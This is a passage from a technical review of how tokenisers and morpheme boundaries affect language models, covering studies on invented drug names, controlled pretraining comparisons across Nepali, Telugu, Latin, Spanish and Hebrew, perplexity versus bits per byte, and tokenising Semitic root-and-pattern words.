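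The vectors of many complex words therefore seem to reflect their parts. But the pieces were often arbitrary (*numeric* could appear as *n* + *umeric*, *num* + *eric* or *numer* + *ic*), and every word also had its own token. In Gemma and Aya, adding pieces that the model had processed separately worked well even in late layers. In the Llama models, adding pieces worked well beyond the first layers only if the model had processed them together.

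Affixes may also have regular effects inside models. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia, 2025) approximated the step from a word to its derived or inflected form with a single matrix, as Marelli and Baroni had done with older word vectors. The approximation matched the models' output about 90 per cent of the time, but it was built from standard word-analogy data, so it mainly describes relations between established words.

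The closest work to the missing experiment concerns invented drug names. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) joined invented stems to real drug endings, as in *dimicillin*, and asked models what the words meant. The ending *-cillin* marks a class of antibiotics. Models often chose the definition that fitted the ending, even though "non-existent drug" was one of the options. They did so less often for controls such as *dimiglimto*, whose ending is also invented.

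Mo and colleagues used the same comparison to measure how far a model relies on the ending of a real name such as *ampicillin*. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct definition, then

affix score = [*p*(*dimicillin*) − *p*(*dimiglimto*)] / [*p*(*ampicillin*) − *p*(*dimiglimto*)]

averaged over ten invented versions. A score near 1 means that the ending alone accounts for nearly all of the model's preference for the right definition. Of 653 real drugs, OLMo-3-7B relied mainly on the ending for 120 and on the whole name for 115. For 384, it didn't reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one.

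OLMo's training text is public, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each name occurs in it. The model relied more on the whole name for frequent drugs (a correlation of 0.17) and more on the ending for rare ones (−0.21 between frequency and affix score). Both correlations are weak, but they are in the direction the two-route theory predicts.

Mo and colleagues then patched hidden states from names with a real ending into names without one. The ending had its main effect at the last token of the name, roughly in layers 2 to 10, and later at the end of the prompt. Models thus seem to integrate an informative affix in an invented word at the word's last token, where they also combine the pieces of familiar words, and in similar layers.

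For three models on two tasks, the affix score didn't correlate significantly with how closely the tokeniser's boundaries matched the division into stem and ending, or with the number of surplus tokens. This suggests that a drug ending doesn't need to be its own token to influence a model. However, the score measures how much a model relies on the ending, not how accurately it interprets the name.

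Drug names are also an unusually easy case. The World Health Organization standardises many of their endings to indicate the type of drug, and *dimi-* has no meaning for a model to combine with *-cillin*. When Mo and colleagues used a familiar stem, as in *tablecillin*, models still tended to treat the word as a real drug, so the ending overrode the stem. Interpreting *tribalize*, by contrast, requires a model to use the meanings of both parts. As of early December 2026, no published patching study appears to cover unseen words that require this.

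## Pretraining the same model with different tokenisers

The most direct way to measure the effect of a tokeniser is to pretrain the same model from scratch several times, changing only the tokeniser. Each model learns with its own tokens from the start, so none has stored meanings under a different split, as BERT had when Hofmann and colleagues changed its input. Using the same tests for every model also avoids comparing well-split words with a different set of badly split ones. If everything else is equal, the tokeniser must have caused any consistent difference in results. However, this design doesn't show which property of the tokeniser was responsible, and keeping everything else equal is difficult in practice.

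### What has to be equal

The models should learn from the same text. Their vocabularies should also be the same size, because token vectors can make up much of a small model. In *Preserving Morphemes*, enlarging the vocabulary from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the model's size from 14 million to 23 million weights.

The models should also train for the same number of steps. In each step, a model processes a fixed number of tokens and then adjusts its weights. A tokeniser that splits words more finely produces more tokens from the same text, so one pass through the text takes more steps. Researchers therefore can't keep both the text and the number of steps equal. The model with the finer tokeniser will either train for more steps on the same text or see less text in the same number of steps.

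In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of training steps rather than the amount of text. They trained 14 models on about 100 billion tokens each, which came to about 471 gigabytes of text with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma-2 but only 100 gigabytes with ByT5's, which treats every byte as a token. They considered fixing the text more problematic because training length strongly affects performance, and some models would have trained for too long or not long enough.

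The usual measure of how well a language model predicts text also causes trouble. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, and it depends on how many tokens there are:

perplexity = 2^(total loss in bits / number of tokens)

Suppose two models each need 80 bits to predict a text of 100 bytes. The first model's tokeniser divides the text into 20 tokens, so the loss is 4 bits per token and the perplexity is 16. The second model's tokeniser produces 25 tokens, so the loss is 3.2 bits per token and the perplexity is 9.2. Both models predict the text equally well, but the second has a much lower perplexity because its loss is averaged over more tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead gives 0.8 bits per byte for both.

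The choice of measure can reverse a result. Táboas García, Przybyła and Wanner (2025), in *Exploring morphology-aware tokenization*, pretrained Spanish models to predict hidden tokens, using either standard BPE or a version that learned its vocabulary from text divided into morphemes. The table compares the best model of each kind.

| Tokeniser | Tokens per word | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
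| Standard BPE | 1.12 | 10.11 | 0.657 |
| Morphology-aware BPE | 1.45 | 7.61 | 0.781 |

The morphology-aware model has lower perplexity than the standard BPE model but higher (worse) bits per byte. The researchers hid tokens at random when training the standard BPE model, but for the morphology-aware model they also hid the rest of the word after each hidden token, so that the model couldn't guess a missing piece from the pieces that followed. When both models were trained and tested with this second method, their bits per byte were nearly equal (0.784 for standard BPE and 0.789 for the morphology-aware model), although standard BPE had about twice the perplexity (15.82 against 7.76).

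### The algorithm or the boundaries

Bostrom and Durrett made an early comparison of this kind in 2020. For both English and Japanese, they pretrained one model with BPE and another with Unigram, using text from Wikipedia. All four models had the architecture of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on several tasks.

| Task | BPE | Unigram |
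|---|---|---|
| English question answering (F1) | 88.2 | 89.3 |
| English inference between sentences (accuracy) | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| English name recognition (F1) | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| Japanese question answering (F1) | 42.1 | 54.4 |

In English, 62.2 per cent of the boundaries Unigram placed were also morpheme boundaries, compared with 38.6 per cent for BPE. Bostrom and Durrett suggested that this might explain Unigram's better results on the tasks.

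The Japanese result makes that explanation doubtful. Japanese had by far the largest gap in task performance, but a smaller gap in alignment than English (3 points of F1 against 11). Bostrom and Durrett point out that the Japanese task had only about 5,000 training examples, against 88,000 for English question answering, so differences from pretraining may have mattered more. Japanese also has no spaces between words, so the two tokenisers could disagree about where words begin. Another disadvantage of BPE is that it has to build long tokens from shorter ones that may hardly ever occur on their own. Its English vocabulary had about 1,500 more of these very rare tokens than Unigram's. Each result comes from a single pretraining run, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

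A later comparison on 17 languages, *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages*, also found that Unigram preserved morpheme boundaries better than BPE. To test whether the boundaries cause the better performance, researchers have to vary the boundaries separately from the algorithm.

In *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025) pretrained 72 small BERT models for Telugu, Hindi and English, each for 175,000 steps on text drawn from 10 million sentences. Their main case was Telugu, an Indian language that builds long words from many suffixes. They trained BPE and Unigram tokenisers on ordinary text, text pre-split by Morfessor, and text pre-split by a rule-based Telugu analyser. The table shows the results for the largest vocabulary, 50,277 tokens. Alignment is the agreement between the tokeniser's boundaries and reference splits,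 from 0 to 1, and the task score is an average over tasks such as sentiment analysis, name recognition and parsing.

| Tokeniser | Alignment | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 0.268 | 65.8 |
| BPE after Morfessor | 0.291 | 67.3 |
| BPE after the analyser | 0.524 | 65.6 |
| Unigram | 0.418 | 77.3 |
| Unigram after Morfessor | 0.381 | 75.6 |
| Unigram after the analyser | 0.791 | 74.3 |

Alignment does not appear to be the reason for Unigram's success. BPE after the analyser had better boundaries than plain Unigram but scored almost 12 points lower. Unigram after the analyser had the best alignment but scored 3 points below plain Unigram. The reference splits came from the same analyser, so the figures overstate the alignment of the tokenisers that used it. At the smallest vocabulary, 8,192 tokens, dividing the text with the analyser first helped both algorithms, but it raised Unigram's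 score by less than a point.

Alignment still seems to have had some effect. When Vemula and colleagues controlled for the algorithm and the method of dividing the text, better alignment was associated with better results in part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition and parsing. It made no significant difference to the other tasks. The analysis covers only 18 Telugu tokenisers, and the researchers describe it as exploratory.

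Unigram's lead is suspiciously large. On the English name-recognition data where Bostrom and Durrett found a difference of 0.2 points, the small BERT models scored 67.4 with BPE and 91.4 with Unigram. A model with a whole-word vocabulary scored 90.4. The position of boundaries seems unlikely to explain a 24-point gap in one experiment and almost none in the other. The models were much smaller than Bostrom and Durrett's, but some other difference in training or fine-tuning may have put BPE at a disadvantage. The published version, by Vemula, Dandapat and colleagues (2025), describes the Hindi and English evaluation as preliminary.

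### Making tokens follow morphemes

Researchers can improve a tokeniser's boundaries by dividing the text before training or by changing how BPE merges symbols. MorphBPE, developed by Ehsaneddin Asgari and colleagues, does the latter by forbidding any merge that would cross a morpheme boundary. For example, it would handle *furiously* as follows.

1. A reference analysis divides the word into *furi*, *ous* and *ly*.
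2. BPE counts neighbouring pairs as usual, but only within these parts. It can merge *l* and *y* into *ly*, and build *ous* from its letters.
3. However often *ous* and *ly* occur together, it never merges them, so *iously* can't become a token.

Frequency still decides which merges happen within a morpheme, and a rare stem can remain in several pieces. The 2025 MorphBPE preprint reported lower training loss and faster learning for English, Russian, Hungarian and Arabic models with 300 million and 1 billion weights. Lower loss per token has the same weakness as lower perplexity, because a tokeniser that makes more tokens tends to make each one easier to predict. Vemula and colleagues also object that many studies in this field treat lower loss or faster learning as proof that a model has become better at language.

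In *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces* (2022), Edward Gow-Smith and colleagues let the algorithm choose the boundaries but made every space a separate token, so that no other token recorded whether it began a word. A stem then has the same token whether it starts a word or follows a prefix, which removes the mismatch that broke up the stem of *superannoying*. They pretrained models with versions of BPE and Unigram modified in this way. The new tokenisers split words more correctly, especially words with prefixes, and the models did better on tasks involving complex words and no worse on general ones. This suggests that some of the harm usually blamed on bad boundaries comes from giving one stem two unrelated vectors.

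The Spanish and Latin experiments used text divided in advance, and the clearest benefits in both were in grammar. Táboas García and colleagues ran their segmenter only while training the tokeniser, which then applied its learned vocabulary to ordinary text. It split *desactivase*, a form of the verb "to deactivate", into *des* + *activ* + *ase*, where standard BPE gave *desac* + *tivas* + *e*. It also split *incomprensible*, which standard BPE kept as one token, into *in* + *comprens* + *ible*.

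The morphology-aware model ranked sentences with correct agreement, for instance between a noun and its adjective, above incorrect ones in 92.6 per cent of cases, against 86.4 per cent for standard BPE. It also predicted the last word of a story passage more often (40.0 per cent against 33.8). It gained a point or less on inference and paraphrase tasks and 2.5 points in judging how similar two sentences were, but the similarity test had only 156 pairs.

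The different ways of hiding tokens make these gains hard to interpret. When Táboas García and colleagues trained the morphology-aware model to predict completely hidden words, it chose the correct agreement only 74.5 per cent of the time, well below standard BPE. The method of hiding tokens changed the result by 18 points, three times the difference between the two main models. They didn't give results on these tests for a standard BPE model trained with the method that worked best for the other tokeniser. Both models made five passes through the text, but this took 53 hours with standard BPE and 91 with the finer tokeniser.

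In *Contextual morphologically-guided tokenization for Latin encoder models*, Hudspeth, Burns and O’Connor (2026) kept the model the same and varied how much morphological information the tokeniser used. They pretrained eight RoBERTa models on 195 million words of Latin, four with WordPiece and four with Unigram. In each group of four, one model used the ordinary algorithm, one had 480 suffixes added to its vocabulary, and two used text divided with Lemlat, a morphological analyser built by Latin specialists.

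Latin words can often be divided in more than one way. *Adversari* is *adversar* + *i* if it is an adjective and *advers* + *ari* if it is a verb. One version always used Lemlat's first analysis, and the other used a part-of-speech tagger to choose the analysis that fitted the sentence. The choice made little difference to the results. The table compares the ordinary tokenisers with the version that used context. Texts described as "different" come from outside the domain of the task's training data.

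| Test | WordPiece | WordPiece with Lemlat | Unigram | Unigram with Lemlat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical features, similar texts | 93.1 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Grammatical features, different texts | 78.9 | 82.3 | 77.7 | 82.1 |
| Names, similar texts | 84.2 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 88.0 |
| Names, different texts | 32.9 | 44.1 | 32.2 | 42.3 |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 59.0 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 59.5 |
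| Whether two texts have one author | 65.4 | 64.6 | 61.3 | 67.3 |

The gains were largest on different texts, which are likely to contain more unfamiliar words. Hudspeth and colleagues explain that a model can identify an unseen word's grammatical features from its ending without knowing what the word means. Separating endings from stems also helps the model recognise a name in a new grammatical form. When the task was to choose the right meaning of a word, Lemlat's divisions slightly improved results with WordPiece but worsened them with Unigram. Hudspeth and colleagues suggest that tokens carrying only grammatical information may add noise in that task.

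Merely adding suffixes to the vocabulary hardly changed how the tokenisers split words or the scores for grammatical features. This makes it more plausible that the better splits produced the larger gains. However, Hudspeth and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned only one model per tokeniser. The Lemlat tokenisers also produced more tokens, raising WordPiece's average from 1.77 to 2.18 per word. If the models made the same number of passes through the text, those with Lemlat received more training.

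### How much of the gain comes from extra training

Kalash Shrestha and Nikhil Pradhan measured the effect of these extra steps in *Preserving Morphemes*. Nepali adds case markers to nouns, so *sarkār* ("government") also appears as *sarkārko* ("of the government") and *sarkārmā* ("in the government"). BPE tends to give each frequent form its own token, so the model has to learn about governments separately for each form. BPE may split forms that are too rare to have their own token anywhere in the word.

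Their system, Papaya, uses a finite-state grammar to mark the boundaries before BPE starts.

1. It looks for a way to spell the word as a known stem followed by a permitted sequence of endings. The list of stems has 18,568 nouns and similar words and 720 verbs, all taken from the training text with the help of a published grammar.
2. If several analyses fit, it generally prefers the one with the longest stem.
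3. If none fits, it strips off endings by simpler rules, except in frequent words, which it leaves whole because they usually only look as if they had an ending.
4. It inserts an invisible character at each boundary. BPE splits the text there, removes the character, and can't merge symbols across the gap.

Plain BPE's boundaries scored 0.218 and Papaya's 0.859 on 607 words that seven native speakers had divided. Shrestha and Pradhan measured consistency by checking whether a stem had the same tokens with an ending as on its own. Plain BPE scored 0.305 and Papaya 0.903.

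Shrestha and Pradhan then pretrained small models with 17 million weights on 400,000 web documents, three times for each main tokeniser. Papaya produced 1.63 tokens per word and plain BPE 1.40. At 65,536 tokens per step, one pass through the documents took 3,061 steps with Papaya and 2,633 with plain BPE, so Papaya's model received 16 per cent more training steps. They therefore trained the plain BPE model again for 3,061 steps.

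| Vocabulary | Plain BPE, one pass | Plain BPE, equal steps | Papaya | Gain after one pass | Gain at equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.4987 | 0.4924 | 0.4879 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 16,000 | 0.4971 | 0.4863 | 0.4809 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 32,000 | 0.4970 | 0.4811 | 0.4735 | 4.7% | 1.6% |

The middle columns give bits per byte, where lower is better. With the main vocabulary of 16,000 tokens, training for equal steps reduces morphology's gain from 3.3 to 1.1 per cent, so about two thirds of the apparent benefit came from extra steps. This comparison slightly favours plain BPE, whose model saw up to a fifth of the documents twice, so 1.1 per cent may be an underestimate.

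Even this gain didn't require accurate boundaries. When Shrestha and Pradhan divided the text with Morfessor instead of the grammar, alignment was only 0.457, but the model reached 0.4802 bits per byte at equal steps, as good as Papaya's. Four versions of the grammar-based segmenter, with accuracy ranging from 0.904 to 0.969, all produced models that scored between 0.4805 and 0.4809. Dividing words into stems and endings seems to help a little, but doing it more accurately doesn't help further, at least in models this small.

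The result also casts doubt on the Spanish comparison. In Spanish, the morphology-aware tokeniser produced about 29 per cent more tokens per word than standard BPE, nearly twice the difference in Nepali, and the standard model received no extra training to compensate.

### Words that the task did not include

In Nepali, better boundaries made no difference to tagging parts of speech or sorting news articles. In recognising names of people, places and organisations, Papaya scored 0.764 and plain BPE 0.755 after the same number of training steps, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was larger before the steps were equalised, when plain BPE scored 0.736.

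The result was different for names containing a word that did not appear in the task's training data. The table includes several other tokenisers that Shrestha and Pradhan tested in the same way.

| Tokeniser | Tokens per word | Alignment | All names | Names with unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BPE, one pass | 1.40 | 0.218 | 0.736 | 0.508 |
| Plain BPE, equal steps | 1.40 | 0.218 | 0.755 | 0.529 |
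| Morfessor + BPE | 1.46 | 0.457 | 0.747 | 0.567 |
| NepBERTa's tokeniser | 1.28 | 0.266 | 0.762 | 0.581 |
| Unigram | 1.78 | 0.525 | 0.758 | 0.585 |
| Papaya | 1.63 | 0.859 | 0.764 | 0.592 |
| BPE with vowel signs cut off | 4.40 | 0.177 | 0.765 | 0.600 |

After the same number of training steps, Papaya led plain BPE on these names by 0.063 (95 per cent interval 0.017 to 0.114). This is the study's best evidence that morphology helps a model with unfamiliar words. But the control in the last row of the table shows that the pieces didn't have to be meaningful. Nepali script writes most vowels as signs attached to consonants, and this control cuts every sign off. It has the worst alignment in the table, yet the model trained with it does slightly better on unseen words than Papaya's.

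One explanation is consistency, which also seemed to matter more than valid boundaries for GPT-4o. The control's consistency was 0.902, almost identical to Papaya's.

This explanation has two problems. First, the control's finer splits gave its model 8,315 training steps, nearly three times as many as Papaya's. Only 16 per cent more steps raised plain BPE from 0.508 to 0.529, so longer training may account for some of the control's success. Second, a model trained with the tokeniser of NepBERTa, an existing Nepali model, reached 0.581, although that tokeniser was poorly aligned, made fewer tokens than plain BPE and was about as inconsistent (0.290). Its vocabulary was almost twice as large, which made the model somewhat bigger, but the result still suggests that the plain BPE model was unusually weak. Each run included only 117 names with unseen words, so the differences among the last four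 rows of the table are too small to rank them.

"Unseen" here means new to the fine-tuning task, and the words may well have occurred in the pretraining text. A model can also recognise a name from the rest of the sentence without knowing what the word means, and it can identify the case or tense of an unfamiliar Latin word from its ending alone, so neither task resembles working out what *tribalize* means.

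A closer test is the English task in which a model decides whether a definition fits a word, which Vemula and colleagues took from Batsuren and colleagues. Their small models scored 55.5 per cent with BPE and 66.6 per cent with Unigram. When Morfessor divided the text first, the BPE model's score barely changed, at 55.1 per cent, while the Unigram model's fell to 60.1 per cent. On a related task, deciding whether a word contains inflection, derivation or compounding, the Unigram model improved slightly, from 80.8 to 82.1 per cent. Clearer boundaries helped it to recognise how words are formed but not to match them with their meanings. These results need repeating because they come from the English experiments in which the BPE models were puzzlingly weak.

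A more radical approach gives each word one vector composed from its parts, so the model no longer has to combine them itself. *Single-Token Compositional Interfaces for Productive Morphology in Global South Languages* tested this with matched models and training data. In Turkish, composed vectors generalised to unseen valid combinations better than either a table of whole words or WordPiece. The gains were clear in Hindi, smaller in Finnish and mixed in Telugu. The Turkish WordPiece baseline came from an already pretrained multilingual model, so that comparison is less controlled than the others. Still, the result suggests that how the parts are combined may matter as well as how the word is divided.

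### Tokeniser effects in larger models

The models in *TokSuite* are larger, with about a billion weights, not counting their token vectors. Altıntaş and colleagues trained them on English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Each model used one of 14 existing tokenisers, including those of GPT-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-3. Where two vocabularies shared a token, its vector started with the same random values in both models.

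They then asked simple questions that most of the models could answer, and changed the wording or spelling in ways that real users might. The changes included typing errors, missing accents and different forms of words. The measure was the share of its original accuracy that a model lost:

relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on changed questions) / accuracy on original questions

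A model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent has a drop of 0.25. The average drop over all types of change ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the tokeniser. For changes to word forms, such as contractions, inflections and derivations, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.31 in English and from −0.07 to 0.11 in the other languages. A negative value means the model did better on the changed questions. Tokenisers can therefore make a substantial difference, even when the architecture and the number of training tokens are the same.

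The most robust model used TokenMonster, whose 32,000 tokens came entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect consistency is the reason, because TokenMonster limits how many ways the same word can be split. For example, it doesn't have separate tokens for *hello* with and without a space before it, which is similar to what Gow-Smith and colleagues aimed for. However, the model's accuracy on the original questions was lower.

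Making the model larger did little to reduce the drop. With Llama's tokeniser, it was 0.26 for models of 300 million and 1 billion weights and 0.22 for one of 7 billion. *TokSuite* measures the whole effect of choosing one tokeniser over another. Its tokenisers had vocabularies ranging from 259 tokens to more than 256,000, and they also differed in algorithm, training text and treatment of numbers and spaces. The results therefore give a rough scale for tokeniser effects in general, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from following morpheme boundaries.

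### Why the studies disagree

The benefit of morphological segmentation depends on the baseline tokeniser. In Telugu and Nepali, plain BPE left much room for improvement, and even Morfessor's rough segmentation helped. Unigram already tends to separate common affixes, and segmenting the text first helped little or did harm in both languages. Latin seems to be an exception, because Lemlat improved Unigram's results on grammar and names as much as it improved WordPiece's. But the ordinary Latin Unigram tokeniser was poor, matching Lemlat's segmentation exactly for only 11 per cent of words, against 20 per cent for WordPiece. When Hudspeth and colleagues trained it on the full text, it split words into single letters so often that they used a 5 per cent sample instead.

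The tests differ too, since Spanish agreement and Latin grammatical features depend directly on word endings, while judging paraphrases and sorting news depend mostly on familiar stems. Averages can also hide an effect on rare words. In Nepali, Papaya's advantage at equal steps was 0.063 on names with unseen words but only 0.009 on all names.

Most of the models are tiny by current standards. The Telugu models had 8.5 million weights excluding their token vectors, the Nepali ones 17 million in total and the Latin ones 110 million. In experiments by Lesci and colleagues, giving a string its own token had a considerably smaller effect in models with 850 million weights than in those with 100 million, and the harm from bad boundaries may shrink in the same way. In *TokSuite*, however, larger models handled misspelt and altered text only slightly better. Shrestha and Pradhan consider it an open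 question whether their gain of about 1 per cent would persist even in models of 50 to 100 million weights.

Finally, respecting morphemes competes with compression. Splitting *incomprensible* into three tokens lets a model share what it learns about *in-* and *-ible* with other words. It also produces more tokens, so training and use require more computation and less text fits into a fixed number of tokens. A frequent word also loses the single vector that could have represented its whole meaning. A larger vocabulary changes this balance, but the direction differs between studies. In Nepali, Papaya's advantage grew with the vocabulary, because plain BPE gained almost nothing from the additional tokens. In Telugu, the rule-based analyser raised BPE's average score by 1.3 points with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens but lowered it by 0.2 with 50,277.

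## Languages whose stems and affixes interleave

WordPiece could have split *overseasoned* into *over* and *seasoned*, because the two are adjacent. But in many Arabic and Hebrew words, the main units of meaning are interleaved, so a tokeniser that cuts words into consecutive pieces can't separate them.

### Roots and patterns

Most Arabic and Hebrew stems combine a root with a pattern. The root is a series of consonants, usually three, that carries a basic meaning. The Arabic root *k-t-b*, for example, has to do with writing. The pattern adds vowels, and sometimes further consonants, and determines what kind of word results. In the table, the digits 1, 2 and 3 mark where the root consonants go. Arabic spelling normally leaves out short vowels, so the last column shows the letters a tokeniser receives.

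| Word | Meaning | Pattern | Written letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *kataba* | he wrote | 1a2a3a | *k t b* |
| *maktab* | office | ma12a3 | *m k t b* |
| *maktūb* | written | ma12ū3 | *m k t ū b* |
| *kātib* | writer | 1ā2i3 | *k ā t b* |

In the first two words the root is an unbroken string, so it could be a token. In *maktūb*, the long vowel separates *kt* from *b*, so the closest a tokeniser can come is *m* + *kt* + *ū* + *b*, which breaks up both the root and the pattern. In *kātib*, the root is split into *k* and *tb*. A larger vocabulary can't solve this, because every token is still a run of neighbouring letters. Single-letter tokens make *k*, *t* and *b* available in every word, but the model then has to infer which letters form the root.

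Arabic also attaches ordinary prefixes and suffixes to the finished stem. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example *wayaktubūnahā* ("and they write it"), which begins with *wa-* ("and") and ends with *-hā* ("it"). A tokeniser can find these outer boundaries without separating the root from the rest of the stem.

The script can obscure the root further. *FIDEL* (2026) points out that Hebrew and Arabic spelling stays close to the bare root because it omits most vowels, whereas Ethiopic spelling includes them. Each Ethiopic character stands for a consonant together with a vowel. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (Antall and Saha, 2026) illustrates this with the Amharic root *s-b-r* ("break"). *Säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbari* ("breaker") share only their first character, because the vowels after *b* and *r* differ.

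Turkish words can be just as complex, but their suffixes follow one another in a fixed order. The stem *yaz-* ("write") forms *yaz-dı* ("wrote"), *yaz-ıl-dı* ("was written") and *yaz-dır-dı* ("had something written"). A suffix's vowels change to suit the stem, but the boundaries remain clear, so splitting the word into consecutive pieces can recover its morphemes.

### Word pieces and prefixes in Hebrew

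Klein and Tsarfaty (2020), in *Getting the ##life out of living*, were early to test how well BERT's subword pieces suit Hebrew. Hebrew attaches prepositions, conjunctions and the article to the next word. For example, *babayit* ("in the house") is written as one word, *bbyt*, in which the article has no letter of its own. Klein and Tsarfaty fine-tuned multilingual BERT to name the parts of speech inside each word, which for *bbyt* are preposition, article and noun, and tried several ways of presenting the words.

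| Input and labels | Words with every label right |
|---|---|
| Morphemes separated by hand, one label each | 94.44% |
| Ordinary pieces, each with the labels of the whole word | 92.45% |
| Ordinary pieces, each with the labels of its own contents | 86.66% |
| Trained on hand-separated morphemes, tested on ordinary pieces | 69.47% |

They concluded from the last result that word pieces don't correspond to morphemes. Part of the drop is due to the experiment's design, because the model was trained and tested on different pieces. The noun in *lmšṭrh* ("to the police") appeared as three short pieces in training but as a single piece, *##mšṭrh*, in the test. When the model could label the whole word, it scored only 2 points lower with ordinary pieces than with perfect segmentation. It could evidently combine poor pieces well enough to recognise parts of speech in newspaper text. The task depends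 mainly on attached prefixes, so it doesn't show whether BERT can identify roots.

The correct way to split some Hebrew words depends on the sentence. For example, *bṣlm* can mean "in their shadow", "their onion" or "in the photographer", or be the name of an organisation. In *Explicit Morphological Knowledge Improves Pre-training of Language Models for Hebrew*, Gueta, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) therefore compared two ways of separating prefixes and suffixes before pretraining. One used a program that chooses an analysis to fit the sentence, while the other cut off any letters that could be a prefix or suffix. They applied WordPiece after each method and trained another model with WordPiece alone. The table gives F1 scores with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

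| Task | WordPiece alone | Split by context | Split by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (NEMO data) | 82.99 | 86.43 | 85.71 |
| Sentence structure | 88.34 | 89.31 | 87.30 |
| Words with several readings | 96.04 | 96.10 | 95.56 |
| Questions (ParaShoot data) | 35.86 | 38.36 | 24.03 |
| Questions (HeQ data) | 58.55 | 54.69 | 44.66 |

Names benefited most, as they did in Nepali and Latin. A name may be new to the model, and Hebrew often attaches a prefix to it. The fixed rules helped with names but did harm elsewhere, probably because they also split off letters that aren't prefixes. They cut *šḥrwr* ("liberation") into *š* + *ḥrwr*, since *š-* can mean "that". But they split "that liberation" into *š* + *šḥrwr*, so the same stem gets different tokens in different words.

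With a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, the advantage of splitting by context seemed to disappear for recognising names and analysing sentence structure. Gueta and colleagues suggest that the larger vocabulary lets the model memorise more word forms without making it better at interpreting new ones. This fits the two-route theory, but they didn't test unseen words separately, and neither method analyses the inside of a stem.

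### Rearranging the letters

SPLINTER, introduced by Gazit, Shmidman and colleagues (2025) in *Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization*, does operate inside the stem, moving the pattern's letters out of the way so that an ordinary tokeniser can find the root. The paper's main example is *la'avod* ("to work"), from the root *ʿ-b-d*. Hebrew spells it *l ʿ b w d*, where *ʿ* is the consonant ayin and *w* represents the vowel *o*. Counting positions from 0, SPLINTER processes it as follows.

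1. Remove *w* from position 3. This leaves *lʿbd*, another Hebrew word.
2. Remove *l* from position 0. This leaves the root, *ʿbd*, and the process stops because only three letters remain.
3. Write each removal as a special character that records the letter and its position, and put these characters before the root: [*w* from 3] [*l* from 0] *ʿ b d*.
4. Pass this sequence to BPE. With a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, BPE produced one token for the two removals and another for the root.

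Ordinary BPE with the same vocabulary size split the word into *lʿ* + *bwd*. The new form loses no information, because inserting *l* at position 0 and then *w* at position 3 restores the original.

SPLINTER identifies pattern letters without a list of roots. It removes each letter of each word in a large corpus, one at a time, and scores each removal by how frequent the resulting word is. It then adds up these scores for every combination of word length, letter and position. Pattern letters get high scores because a language has far fewer patterns than roots, so the same letters keep appearing in the same places.

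Gazit and colleagues pretrained a Hebrew BERT on this rearranged text and compared it with DictaBERT, an existing model with the same training data and settings. F1 on answering questions about a text rose from 72.9 to 74.4. Accuracy at separating prefixes rose from 99.1 to 99.3 per cent, and the two models scored the same on sentence structure. In one example, DictaBERT failed to connect *xafirato* ("his excavation") in the text with *xafirot* ("excavations") in the question and gave the wrong year, while the new model answered correctly.

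These gains are small, and they come from one pretrained model of each kind. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, ordinary BPE already averaged only 1.15 tokens per Hebrew word, so most words had their own token even without SPLINTER. SPLINTER might matter more in multilingual models (GPT-4o has only about 2,300 tokens for Hebrew), but Gazit and colleagues didn't train one. It also produces slightly more tokens than ordinary BPE, and it is less suited to Malay, in which some affixes go inside or around the stem.

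Antall and Saha designed an experiment in Amharic to test whether the roots themselves are responsible for a gain, which comparing SPLINTER with ordinary tokenisation can't show. Their tokeniser represents a word by up to four tokens, for its prefix, root, pattern and suffix. As a control, they replaced each word's root token with a random one, so that related words no longer shared a root, and kept everything else the same, including the number of tokens. They trained small models from scratch to recognise names, and repeated the experiment with new code and a different root analyser.

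| Comparison (difference in F1) | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Real roots against random roots | +4.9 | +4.7 |
| Random roots against BPE | +4.3 | −3.4 |
| Real roots against BPE | +9.1 | +1.3 |

Real roots helped by almost the same amount in both experiments. The results of the comparison with BPE differed because the finer splits helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. A study that compared only real roots with BPE could have found a large benefit or almost none.

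The models had at most 2 million weights and learned from 1,750 sentences. Even with real roots, the first experiment's F1 was only 25.9. The figures above come from a classifier that averaged over all of a word's tokens. When it used only the first token, every version of the root tokeniser in the first experiment scored slightly below BPE. Still, this is good evidence that sharing a token between words from the same root helps the model learn them. In a translation test, there was no detectable difference between real and random roots, but the analyser covered only 60 per cent of the words.

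### Turkish and Hebrew verbs

Samo and Merlo (2026), in *Modelling the Morphology of Verbal Paradigms*, asked which kinds of tokens preserve the differences between verb forms. They used four forms in Turkish and Hebrew: active, passive, causative ("make someone write") and the passive of the causative. Turkish marks these with suffixes and Hebrew with different patterns. Each test item showed a small network pairs of sentences for three of the forms and one sentence for the fourth. The network had to choose the sentence that completed the fourth pair from four candidates. It received only the average of each sentence's token vectors.

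In Turkish, two very different tokenisations worked about equally well. BERTurk, a Turkish model, used 1.9 tokens per verb and usually kept the passive or causative marker attached to the stem, while Google's ELECTRA used 5.2. In Hebrew, however, AlephBERT, a Hebrew model with 1.3 tokens per verb, reached an average F1 of 0.835, while ELECTRA split Hebrew into single letters and scored 0.333, close to chance.

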